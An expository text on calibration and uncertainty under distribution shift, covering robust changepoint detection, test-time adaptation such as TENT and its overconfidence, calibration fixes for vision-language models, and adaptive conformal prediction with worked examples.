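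One can combine the run-length model with WoLF's weights by treating each weight as an increase in the noise variance. In the earlier example, a single reading of 50 then leaves the probability of a change at about 1%, its value before the reading. A single reading of 5 raises it to only 3%, compared with 77% in the unprotected model, but three such readings in a row raise it to about 90%. The combined model needs two more readings than the unprotected one to detect the change, but a single fault no longer makes it discard what it learned from earlier readings.

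In the BONE paper, Duran-Martin and colleagues tested this combination on a simulated regression problem with frequent outliers and a 1% chance at each step that the true coefficients changed. The unprotected changepoint model kept resetting in response to outliers. Until the first real change, it did worse than a model that assumed no changes, but that fixed model failed once the coefficients changed. The combination had the lowest error of the three over 30 runs. After a change, its error rose about as fast as the others' but soon fell again.

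A reset leaves any such system vulnerable for a while, because it has few readings to judge the next one by. Duran-Martin found a similar weakness in an experiment with a small neural network. All the filters did worst at the start of the stream, when they had too little data to tell a normal reading from an outlier.

### When the stream cannot settle it

These calculations assume that faults are independent. A sensor stuck at 50 produces the same readings as a real jump to 50 with little noise, so waiting longer would only make the system more confident in a false change. The same is true if a hospital starts recording a diagnosis under the wrong code, or if an attacker submits the same false label many times.

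Only information from outside the stream can separate these cases. A second sensor with its own power supply and wiring helps because the two are unlikely to fail at once. If each is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are faulty in one reading out of 10,000, and even then they would rarely agree on the wrong value. For labels, a hospital can ask a specialist to review a few of the surprising cases.

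News of an event can help even before the data change. Grid operators knew about the lockdown in March 2020 from public announcements, and hospitals knew about the pandemic before they had enough cases to retrain a sepsis model. An operator can use this knowledge by temporarily raising the hazard rate. In the sensor example, after one reading of 5, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the probability of a change from 77% to 99.7%. The higher rate also makes the system more likely to mistake a fault for a change, so the operator should lower it again once the expected change has appeared or failed to appear.

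## Adapting without labels, and the overconfidence it causes

A Kalman filter corrects itself by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. A vision model on a car or a hospital scanner often can't do this because its new images come without labels. Test-time adaptation updates the model anyway, most commonly by using the network's own confidence in place of the missing labels.

### How TENT updates a network

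*Tent* (2020) introduced the method that much later work extends or tries to repair. TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network on a common scale. For a feature $h_i$ of image $i$, such a layer computes

$$z_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-m}{v}+\beta$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers learned in training. A deployed network normally keeps using the $m$ and $v$ of its training data. TENT replaces them with the values for the current batch, then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of its predictions, which it can compute without labels.

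A network with a single feature shows the effect of both steps. Suppose $z_i$ is the score for class A over class B, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. In daytime training images, the feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four night images have features of −4, −3.5, −2.5 and −2. With the training statistics, all four scores are negative, so the network predicts B for every image. The batch has mean −3 and standard deviation 0.79. With these statistics, the scores become −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, so the network predicts A for the last two images.

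This first step works only if the batch contains a reasonable mixture of classes. If all four images belonged to class B, the layer would still centre their scores on zero and assign two of them to A.

The second step lowers the entropy. With two classes, a score $s$ and a probability $p$ for class A, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p(1-p)$$

A gradient descent step therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, whatever the true class is. In the example, the positive and negative scores balance, so $\beta$ stays at 0, but $\gamma$ rises with every step. The table shows the result once $\gamma$ has reached 2.

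| Feature | True class | Probability of A, $\gamma=1$ | Probability of A, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | B | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| −3.5 | A | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| −2.5 | A | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| −2 | A | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The network classifies three of the four images (75%) correctly both before and after adapting. Its average confidence rises from 72% to 85%, so it goes from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident. It also becomes more confident in its wrong answer for the second image.

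Real networks have many normalisation layers, each with many features, so the updates can also move images across the boundary between classes, often in the right direction. *Tent* reports lower error on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, including a then-record result on ImageNet-C. It also claims that entropy, unlike other substitute objectives, needs no limit on how far the updates go, but later work contradicts this. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that updating on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance, and that a method called EATA therefore skips them. Skipping these inputs doesn't filter out confident mistakes, which have low entropy.

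### Rising calibration error on a stream that did not change

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran TENT on a stream of CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The calibration error rose steadily and had roughly tripled by the end of the stream. The type of noise stayed the same throughout, so the updates themselves, rather than a change in the data, made the network overconfident.

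Changes in the data can also affect calibration, even when the network stays fixed. When Nam and colleagues tested a fixed network on images with 15 kinds of corruption in turn, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images. But the ECE fluctuated a lot in between, and the errors occurred at quite different confidence levels at the end than at the start.

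Adapting without labels can also leave a network underconfident. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran TENT on ImageNet images with artificial fog. Throughout the stream, ResNet-34, an older network, was overconfident, while EfficientNet-B0 was underconfident. Some sharpening should help an underconfident network, but in this test the gap between confidence and accuracy never closed. An operator without labels cannot tell whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

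### Confidence from agreement between altered copies

Nam and colleagues propose measuring how stable the network's answer is instead of using the confidence it outputs. Their method, SICL, assumes that an image has content, which determines its class, and style, such as contrast or colouring, which does not. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer's output as the style. It adds random noise to these values to make 20 altered copies of that output, then runs the rest of the network on each. The confidence is the share of copies that give the original answer, so if 19 of the 20 do, it is 0.95.

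The table gives the ECE, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 adapting with TENT. In the "fixed" columns each stream had one kind of corruption, and in the "changing" columns the corruption varied. PseudoCal fits a temperature on artificial images made by blending pairs of images.

| Source of the confidence | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, changing | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
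| Temperature fitted beforehand | 22.7 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 51.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16.3 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| PseudoCal | 9.4 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.2 |
| Agreement of altered copies | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| *Accuracy of the network* | *77.1* | *77.2* | *52.7* | *45.7* |

SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 combinations of dataset, stream, network and adaptation method. Nam and colleagues report an average advantage of 13 percentage points over the mean of four rivals, but one of those rivals did very badly. Against the best rival for each dataset and stream, the advantage was 2.5 to 8.3 points, which is still substantial. The ImageNet results need some caution because ten of the twelve figures for temperature scaling are the same on the fixed and changing streams, which looks like a copying error.

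The method's main weakness appears when the network collapses and gives every image the same class with complete certainty. This also minimises entropy, so repeated updates can push the network towards it. All 20 copies then agree and the confidence is 1, although the answer no longer depends on the image. To detect this, SICL makes a second set of copies with damaged content and multiplies the confidence by the share of them that change the answer. If 4 of 20 damaged copies keep the answer, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.76. In a fully collapsed network, all of them keep it and the confidence drops to zero. The rule also lowers the confidence of a network that still recognises the object despite the damage.

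Nam and colleagues accept that calibration only limits the harm, since it cannot repair a network that no longer recognises images. In one of their results, a ResNet-101 adapting with EATA on CIFAR-100 was right on only 19.4% of images. SICL's confidence estimates were still fairly close to the network's accuracy, with an ECE of 5.6%.

### Why a temperature fitted beforehand falls behind

In the one-feature example, doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect as halving the temperature. If the developers fitted a temperature of 1.5 before release, the updates will have cancelled that correction by the time $\gamma$ reaches 1.5. At $\gamma=2$, the scores are sharper than the original network's uncorrected scores. The right temperature also depends on accuracy, which changes as the data change.

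This is why the results in the table are erratic. On CIFAR-100, the ECE with a fixed temperature was 9.6% under a single corruption and 51.7% under changing ones, while on CIFAR-10 it was lower under changing corruptions. Nobody could have predicted from the held-out data whether changing corruptions would raise or lower the ECE.

A fixed temperature works better when adaptation restarts for each image, as in test-time prompt tuning (TPT), because the network then never moves far from its original state.

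### Three remedies for vision-language models

TPT works on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text about each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP can do this without training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. TPT makes many cropped or otherwise altered copies of one image, keeps those with confident predictions, and averages their predictions. It then adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of that average and uses the adjusted prompt to classify the original image.

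Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured how adaptation changes confidence when the answer stays the same. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult, TPT left the answer unchanged for 83% of images. Accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, but average confidence rose by 12.9 percentage points and ECE by 10.5. With DPE, a method that adjusts the reference point for each class, 61% of answers were unchanged, and confidence in them rose by 29.5 points.

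Their remedy, ZAEC, prevents adaptation from lowering the entropy of CLIP's predictions. It runs CLIP on each image with and without adaptation. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropy equals that of the unadapted prediction. Otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.6 to dog and 0.4 to wolf, and adaptation changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers the probability of wolf to 0.6, so the prediction is still wolf, but with the same confidence CLIP had in dog before adaptation.

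*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entropy objective itself. Let $p_{\text{aug}}$ be the average prediction on the altered copies and $p$ the prediction on the original image. The method minimises the divergence $\text{KL}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,p)$, which is zero when the two predictions match. If two copies give "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. TPT would push that average towards 1, while the new objective reaches its minimum when the original image also gets 0.6. Before averaging, the method sharpens confident predictions and flattens uncertain ones. On photographs of textures, wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.61 with entropy minimisation and 0.36 with the new objective.

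*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third method, E-CoTS, which adjusts the temperature after prompt tuning and averages predictions on weakly and strongly altered copies of the input. The table gives averages over variants of ImageNet. Each group of rows comes from a separate study, so small differences between groups mean little.

| Study | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
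|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 5.0% |
| | TPT | 59.8% | 12.1% |
| | TPT with fixed temperature | 59.8% | 6.7% |
| | TPT with entropy floor | 59.8% | 5.6% |
| | DPE | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| | DPE with fixed temperature | 63.9% | 10.8% |
| | DPE with entropy floor | 63.9% | 6.7% |
| Choi and colleagues | TPT | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| | New objective | 59.6% | 3.6% |
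| Liang and colleagues | TPT | 60.7% | 11.9% |
| | E-CoTS | 63.0% | 5.4% |

The new objective has the lowest calibration error, but Choi and colleagues designed it for prompt tuning. The entropy floor works with any adaptation method, including more accurate ones, and never changes the ranking of the classes. A fixed temperature can worsen calibration even in this setting. With TDA, a method that stores features of earlier images, it raised the ECE on one ImageNet variant from 1.5% to 11.0%.

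The entropy floor relies on CLIP's original uncertainty being about right. On Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects, CLIP was underconfident, and DPE's sharpening cut the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%. ZAEC raised it again to 5.4%. Overconfidence in the unadapted model is probably more dangerous. If a shift has already caused it, as heavy corruption did in the older networks in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, an entropy floor preserves it.

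### What Bayesian versions assume in place of labels

A Bayesian might hope to avoid all this by updating a posterior on the unlabelled inputs. For an ordinary classifier, Bayes' rule does not allow it. The network models the label given the input and does not model the inputs, so the likelihood of an unlabelled input is

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(x)=p(x)$$

The probabilities over $y$ add up to one for every setting of the weights, so $\theta$ drops out of the likelihood and the posterior equals the prior. A state-space model with a drift rule, like the one Corrales and Ríos Insua use, specifies how fast the weights may be changing but not in which direction. With this likelihood, the posterior would only grow wider, which accurately reflects growing uncertainty about the weights but doesn't adapt them.

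Something else has to make the inputs informative. One option is to treat confidence as evidence and multiply the prior by

$$\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_i H_i(\theta)\Big)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction on input $i$. Suppose one weight setting has an average entropy of 0.2 over ten images and another has 0.6. With $\lambda=1$, the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of about 55, whether or not its answers are right. TENT's assumption has moved into the prior.

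The original training data can provide a better starting point. Kim and colleagues describe PETAL, which fits a simplified SWAG posterior during the original training and later uses it to penalise updates that move the weights to improbable values. This limits the damage from a run of bad updates, but the developers must fit the posterior before release, and the penalty favours old knowledge even when it is out of date.

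Another option is to model the inputs too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration*, assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster with its own mean $\mu_c$, covariance $\Sigma_c$ and frequency $\pi_c$:

$$p(x)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

Under the cluster model, an unlabelled input carries information because it shows where the clusters lie. The system uses the original model's predictions to match clusters to classes. If that model assigns ten images of class B to class A with a probability of 0.8 each, they add 8 to A's count and only 2 to B's, and pull A's mean towards them. Xu and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on video with sound when either the images or the sound is corrupted. This supports the cluster model for such corruptions, though a lasting error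 in the assignments would distort the clusters.

Kim and colleagues use Bayesian tools in MIRA but don't claim that it computes a posterior. MIRA adds random noise to the network's last layer, uses mutual information to measure disagreement between the noisy copies, and gives inputs with high disagreement less influence on the update. For each batch, it sets the noise high enough to cause some disagreement but low enough that most predictions stay the same. Kim and colleagues report gains in accuracy and calibration on several benchmarks. They explicitly assume that predictions unchanged by the noise are more likely to be right, but a mistake that all the noisy copies share keeps its full influence on the update.

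Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list what each common substitute for labels requires.

| Substitute | What has to be true | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | The original model is reasonably calibrated on the new inputs | Reinforces confident mistakes, or collapses |
| Agreement between altered copies | The alterations do not change the correct answer | Copies share the same error |
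| Reconstructing the input | Features that help reconstruction also help the task | Reconstruction improves but the task does not |
| The model's own labels | Most first predictions are right | Early errors confirm themselves |

### One malicious input in a batch

TENT uses statistics computed across the batch, so an attacker who controls one input can change the predictions on other users' inputs in the same batch, which is not possible with a fixed network. Suppose the attacker adds a fifth image to the four night images, with a feature of 7. The mean rises from −3 to −1 and the standard deviation from 0.79 to about 4. The four original images now have scores between −0.74 and −0.25, so the network assigns all of them to B, including the two that it had correctly assigned to A. If TENT also updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on this batch, some of the damage carries over to the next batch.

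Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on real image networks and tried several defences, which reduce the harm but do not remove it. One defence mixes the batch's statistics with those from training. Giving the batch a weight of 10% cuts both the attacker's influence on the mean and the useful correction for darkness to a tenth. Using the median instead of the mean resists a single extreme value, but not an attacker who controls half the batch. Larger batches dilute one bad input but make users wait longer.

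Systems can also exclude suspicious inputs from the update. SoTTA, a method for noisy streams, learns only from inputs with confident predictions. Nam and colleagues filtered by their agreement score instead, and SoTTA's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4% on a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with handwritten digits. The digits were irrelevant to the task but not designed to mislead the system, and an attacker could design inputs that pass the filter.

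### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of inputs, and then the meaning of the classes changes so that every correct label is swapped. The inputs look exactly as they did before. Any method that uses only the inputs and its own predictions will make the same updates and give the same answers in both worlds, so it will be right 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. Its average confidence $c$ will be the same too, and

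$$|c-0.9|+|c-0.1|\ \ge\ 0.8$$

At least one of the two calibration gaps is therefore 0.4 or more. More inputs, a better posterior or a better measure of agreement cannot lower this minimum, because none of them provides information about which world the system is in.

Most of the methods above assume that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Kim and colleagues, for example, specify a covariate shift, which is reasonable for fog and sensor noise. In the sepsis case, a method that adapts without labels might have detected the unusual patients, but it could not have learned that fever now indicated something different. Entropy minimisation might well have made the model more confident in its old interpretation of fever.

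In the two-world example, a few labels give strong evidence about which world the model is in. Each label that matches the model's answer multiplies the odds in favour of the unchanged world by nine, so three matching labels multiply them by 729.

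## Prediction sets that keep their error rate on a changing stream

A system that receives the true answer after each prediction can also use it to adjust the size of its prediction sets without changing the network. A prediction set is a list of possible answers, or a range of numbers, that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Conformal prediction can build these sets around any existing model, using the size of the model's errors but not their cause.

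### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The developers first choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits the model's output for input $x$ badly. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability of the class. They then take labelled examples that the network did not train on, say 99 skin photographs, and compute the score of the correct class for each. If they accept a miss rate of 10%, the threshold $q$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new photograph, the prediction set contains every class that scores no higher than the threshold:

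$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le q\}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.75 and, for one photograph, the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a mole, 0.3 to another benign growth and 0.1 to melanoma. The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the set contains the two benign classes but not melanoma. For a numerical prediction $\hat y$, the usual score is the absolute error $|y-\hat y|$, and the set is the interval from $\hat y-q$ to $\hat y+q$.

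The guarantee assumes that the 99 held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true class. For a miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out cases, the threshold is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and

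$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This argument holds for any network. A poor network has the same coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer) as a good one, but its sets are larger. The 90% is an average over both new cases and possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out photographs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across samples. The 90% is also an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for some of them.

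### How drift breaks the guarantee

If later cases differ systematically from the held-out ones, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian and its 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation then doubles, the same interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations either side, and its coverage falls to 59%.

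*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured losses of coverage on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95%. On randomly chosen test data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of points on every dataset. The hardest tests used conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training set or an engine with a new kind of fault. On these tests, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. They included Bayesian networks and ensembles as well as conformal methods.

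Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. If 10% of the held-out images but 50% of the new ones show night scenes, each night score counts five times and each day score 0.56 times when the threshold is computed. The method requires good estimates of the weights, enough held-out cases of the new kind, and an unchanged relation between input and label. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, it gave no finite interval for 85% of points, and it covered only 67% of the few concrete specimens for which it did give one. Giving no finite interval was correct when the held-out data contained nothing similar, but it leaves an operator without usable predictions when conditions are new.

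### A threshold that moves after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to correct the sets with the true answers as they arrive. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), adjusted the miss rate from which the system calculates its threshold. Later versions move the threshold directly. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the set in round $t$ missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The next threshold is

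$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, ran this rule with a target $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a step $\eta$ of 0.05. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each hit lowers it by 0.005, so one miss in ten rounds leaves the threshold where it started.

Suppose the threshold has settled at 0.4, and a change in the data raises every score to about 0.8. The system misses nine times in a row, which brings the threshold to 0.805. If the scores later return to their old level, the threshold takes about 80 hits to come back down, so the sets stay too large for much longer than they were too small. With a step of 0.005, the system would miss 89 times before the threshold caught up.

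The size of an error does not affect the update. A faulty reading of 50 raises the threshold by 0.045, the same amount as a narrow miss, so ACI limits the effect of an outlier without the special weights that a robust Kalman filter needs.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of stock prices. They compared it with a version that recalculated its threshold from the last 1,250 trading days but never changed its target rate. That version's coverage fell badly on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent errors at a 10% rate would produce. The four stocks in their main comparison were ones on which the simpler version had clearly failed, but ACI did well on all 12 they examined.

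ACI's coverage still depended on the choice of score. Gibbs and Candès had divided each error by the volatility their model predicted for that day. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the typical size of the error changed with the market's volatility.

### Deriving the long-run bound

Adding up the updates from round 1 to round $T$ cancels all the thresholds in between:

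$$q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\alpha)=\eta\,(\text{misses}-\alpha T)$$

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold starts in that range. If the threshold rises above 1, the set contains every possible answer, so the system cannot miss and the threshold falls. If it drops below 0, the set is empty, so the system must miss and the threshold rises. It can therefore leave the range by one update at most, and always stays between −0.005 and 1.045. Any two of its values differ by at most 1.05, which gives

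$$\big|\text{misses}-0.1\,T\big|\ \le\ \frac{1.05}{0.05}=21$$

After 1,000 rounds, the number of misses is between 79 and 121, so the miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the target. The derivation makes no assumption about how the data arise, so the bound holds under any drift, even if an attacker chooses each answer after seeing the set. It also applies to any 1,000 consecutive rounds, so a month with too few misses cannot offset a distant month with too many, as it could if calibration were measured over a whole year. But the bound is nearly useless for short stretches, since it allows up to 31 misses in 100 rounds.

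A larger step tightens the bound. With $\eta=0.5$ it is 3 instead of 21, but every miss then raises the threshold by 0.45, and the sets alternate between very large and very small.

### What the bound leaves open

A method can satisfy the bound without learning anything. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the largest possible set in 90% of rounds and the smallest in the other 10%. If it repeats a cycle of nine all-inclusive sets and one empty set, its number of misses always differs from the target by less than one. The sets are useless, yet their long-run coverage is closer to the target than ACI's. An operator therefore has to check the size of the sets as well as the miss rate.

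*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains why researchers accept coverage that holds only on average over time. On an arbitrary sequence, the next case may be unlike anything before it, so no method can guarantee coverage in a particular round unless its prediction set includes every possible answer.

ACI's coverage also fluctuates on a stable stream. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a fixed step, it reaches both 0% and 100% infinitely often. At a step of 0.05, the empty sets that give 0% coverage are mostly a theoretical concern. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so coverage is typically between 85% and 95%. Sets that include every possible answer are a more realistic problem, since a single miss at a threshold of 0.96 produces one.

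Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by shrinking the step over time, for example with $\eta_t=t^{-0.6}$. On a stable stream, the coverage in each round then converges to 90%. The guarantee for other streams becomes weaker, and after 1,000 rounds it keeps the miss rate within 12.6 percentage points of the target instead of 2.1. The threshold also adapts more slowly. By round 10,000, a miss raises it by less than 0.004, so a late change in the data would cause a long run of misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their guarantee to steps that grow again after the system detects a change.

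In their experiments, average coverage over windows of 1,000 rounds looked steadier with the fixed step than with the shrinking one. They attribute this to overcorrection. After several misses in a row, the fixed-step method gives an unnecessarily large set that is certain to contain the next answer. This brings the average back up, so an operator who monitored only that average would have preferred the worse method.

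The bound also doesn't protect subgroups, and neither does good overall calibration. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies methods that guarantee coverage within each group. The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but the limit of 21 then applies to fewer rounds. If 200 of 1,000 patients are children, the bound allows up to 41 misses among them, or about 20%.

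Finally, every update requires the true answer. If each answer arrives $d$ rounds late, up to $d$ old misses can still raise the threshold after the sets have become all-inclusive. With this delay, the same derivation gives a limit of $21+d$ on the rounds whose answers have arrived, so a delay of 100 rounds loosens the limit from 21 to 121. A system that never receives true answers, as in test-time adaptation, cannot run ACI.

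### The price of a tight limit on misses

Keeping the total number of misses close to its target makes the individual sets less accurate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate how much accuracy any method must give up. They require that

$$\big|\text{misses}-\alpha T\big|\ \le\ \kappa\,T^{1-\beta}\qquad\text{for every } T$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how tight the limit is. At $\beta=1$ the excess must stay below a constant, as it does under ACI with a fixed step. At $\beta=1/2$ it may grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

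They measure the cost on stable data. The comparison is with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and whose sets have exactly 90% coverage in every round, given everything that came before. The cost is the expected number of rounds in which the true answer belongs to one of the two sets but not the other. The smallest cost that a method can guarantee grows as

$$T^{\max(1/2,\ \beta)}$$

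Learning the right threshold from data already causes regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. The limit adds to this because even the ideal predictor would exceed it. The ideal predictor misses independently with probability 10% in each round, so its total number of misses has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt T$, which is 300 after a million rounds. A method that must keep its excess below 21 therefore has to depart from the ideal sets repeatedly. If the limit grows faster than $\sqrt T$, random fluctuations rarely reach it. Enforcing long-run coverage therefore doesn't make regret grow faster for $\beta$ up to $1/2$, although it can increase regret by a constant factor. At $\beta=0.7$, regret after a million rounds would be about 16,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

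The method that achieves this rate runs split conformal prediction on all past scores. It changes a set only if the next result could break the limit, replacing it with a set containing every possible outcome to prevent a miss or an empty set to force one. ACI with shrinking steps has a rate of $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$, which grows faster for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, because ACI moves its threshold after every round whether or not the limit is near. Simulations of 250,000 rounds were consistent with both rates.

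Giving a doctor an empty prediction set just to use up an allowance of misses would be absurd. Gui and colleagues also analyse separate limits on too many and too few misses, and find that the looser limit determines how fast the penalty grows. An operator who sets only the upper limit therefore never has to cause a miss deliberately, and the penalty still grows only as $\sqrt T$.

The theorem measures efficiency only on stable data, and the optimal method may do badly after a change. In the example where the model's errors doubled, split conformal prediction missed 41% of answers. Once the excess misses reached the limit, and until the method had collected enough new scores, about three-quarters of the sets would have to include every possible answer to bring the miss rate back to 10%. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep sets informative under drift while maintaining a guarantee for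 every sequence.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, address drift by giving up that guarantee. Their method monitors the scores and discards the old held-out data when it detects a change. It keeps coverage in each round about as close to the target as any method can, both after abrupt jumps and under gradual drift. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent, which is not true of hourly electricity demand, for example.

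### Recomputing old errors after a change

Most versions of ACI store each error as it was at the time of the prediction. After an abrupt change, the model makes large errors until it learns the new pattern. Those errors remain in the calibration data and keep the intervals wide even after the model has adapted.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, which first appeared in 2025, recompute all the stored errors whenever a new answer arrives. Each new error measures how badly the current model would predict a past example if that example had not been in its training data. Refitting the model once for every example would take far too long, but for some models there is a shortcut:

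$$\text{error without example } i=\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{1-S_{ii}}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model fitted to all the examples, and $S_{ii}$ measures how strongly $y_i$ influences the model's prediction for $x_i$. If the error of $\hat f$ on an example is 0.4 and $S_{ii}$ is 0.2, the error on that example would be 0.5 if the model were fitted without it. ACI then adjusts the target rate as usual, so its long-run guarantee still applies.

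In a simulation whose linear pattern changed abruptly after 250 rounds, recomputing the errors reduced the average interval width from 4.13 to 2.89 with the same regression model. This 30% reduction is the largest improvement that Jun and Ohn claim. In a simulation with a curved pattern, the reduction was 19%. Part of the gain comes from removing excess coverage. In the linear simulation, the wider intervals covered 95.5% of answers and the narrower ones covered 90.5%, against a target of 90%. With Gaussian errors, that difference in coverage alone would account for a reduction of about 17%.

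The shortcut works for kernel ridge regression and similar models, whose predictions are weighted sums of past answers, but not for ordinary neural networks. Its computing time and memory grow with the square of the number of stored examples. Jun and Ohn kept a window of the latest 250 examples and found that the results depend heavily on the window's length, because a long window retains outdated examples and a short one makes coverage unstable.

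### Safety filters for control

A safety filter lets a robot or car follow its usual controller until a learned model predicts danger, then switches to a more cautious controller. Developers normally use a fixed threshold of predicted safety for switching, but that threshold can be wrong in situations that were rare in the model's training data.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) makes the level adaptive. After each step, the filter compares the safety value that the model predicted for the chosen action with a value computed from the next camera image. Only shortfalls count as errors, since an action that turns out safer than expected does no harm. ACI adjusts a high quantile of past shortfalls, which the filter subtracts from the next prediction. If the result is too low, the filter switches controllers.

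They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table gives averages per run.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the cautious controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed level | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 40% target miss rate | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, 10% target miss rate | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

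With a target of 40%, the adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one and reached more goals, but both filters made the car far less useful than it was without one. The table also counts a step as unsafe if the learned model gives it a negative safety value, so the same model both guides the filter and is used to evaluate it. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits how often the model's later values fall below the filter's predictions in the long run, but not how often the car hits something. A long-run average is also weak protection when a single miss can mean a crash, and nobody has proved that the cautious controller is safe.

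When prediction sets are used for control, they influence the data. A robot that keeps a wider margin takes different routes and encounters different situations. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating such margins can invalidate the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which assumes that future scores come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. ACI's bound still applies because it holds for any sequence, including one shaped by the system's own actions.

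### Conformal sets and Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian model can also give a 90% interval by leaving out the most extreme 10% of its predictive distribution. The table compares what the three kinds of interval require.

| Interval | Assumption | Guarantee | Labels after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | The prior, the likelihood and any model of drift are right, and the posterior is accurate | 90% probability for each input and each round | Only for updating |
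| Split conformal | Held-out and new cases are exchangeable | At least 90% on average | None |
| ACI | Scores have known limits | Close to 90% over long stretches | Every round |

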